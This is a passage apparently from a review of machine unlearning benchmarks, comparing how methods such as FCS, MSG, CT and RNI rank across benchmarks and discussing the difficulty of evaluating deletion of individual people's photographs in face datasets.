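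| Method | Place in competition | *Deep Unlearn*, best group: retention deviation / indiscernibility (of 9) | MUBox, forget accuracy | MUBox, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCS | 1 | 6 / 5 | +9.80 | −0.65 |
| MSG | 2 | 8 / 9 | −2.20 | −8.73 |
| CT | 5 | 7 / 9 | −21.90 | −27.38 |
| RNI | 7 | 2 / 7 | +7.50 | −3.41 |

After unlearning with the top-ranked method in MUBox, the model still classified almost all the forgotten images correctly. CT reduced test accuracy by 27 points in MUBox but by only about 6 in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Cadet and colleagues, who had tuned it for that dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues left CT out of their analysis because they couldn't reproduce it. These benchmarks rank each method with particular settings, so its rank may change if a user tunes it differently.

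### Forgetting people instead of classes

A company is more likely to receive a request to delete one person's photographs than an entire class, such as frogs. Benchmarks can test this kind of deletion with face data, but the difficulty depends on what the model predicts. If the model identifies people, as in the face demonstration of Andreou and colleagues, each person is a class, so deleting someone is class-wise forgetting and the target forget accuracy is zero.

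If the model predicts age, the training data still includes other people in the deleted person's age group, so the target accuracy on the forget set is much higher. In the competition, the forget set held about 2% of the training images, and no person had photographs in both the forget and retain sets. The retrained model labelled 85.6% of the forgotten images correctly. The original model scored 96.43% on test images, and removing so little data should hardly change that.

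This gap of about 11 points contrasts with the results for random CIFAR-10 subsets, where forget and test accuracy are nearly equal. A likely reason is that the test set contained other photographs of people in the retain set, since the organisers describe separating people only between the forget and retain sets. Methods that use accuracy on held-out images to decide when to stop would then have a target that is far too high. Cadet and colleagues' results on UTKFace fit this explanation. They deleted random photographs instead of whole people, and the retrained model scored 75% on the forgotten images and 76% on the test images.

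The competition's forget set was also unbalanced, with images from only two of the ten age groups and the great majority from one of them. It therefore differed from the retain set in both people and ages, whereas a random CIFAR-10 subset does not differ systematically from the rest of the training data. The competition's forget set may be closer to a real deletion request, but it makes it harder to tell why a method fails.

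According to Cadet and colleagues, MU-Bench, a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, covers nine datasets of images, text, speech and video, with tasks that include classification and generation. Its evaluation needs no retrained model, which makes larger models practical to test but removes the usual standard of comparison.
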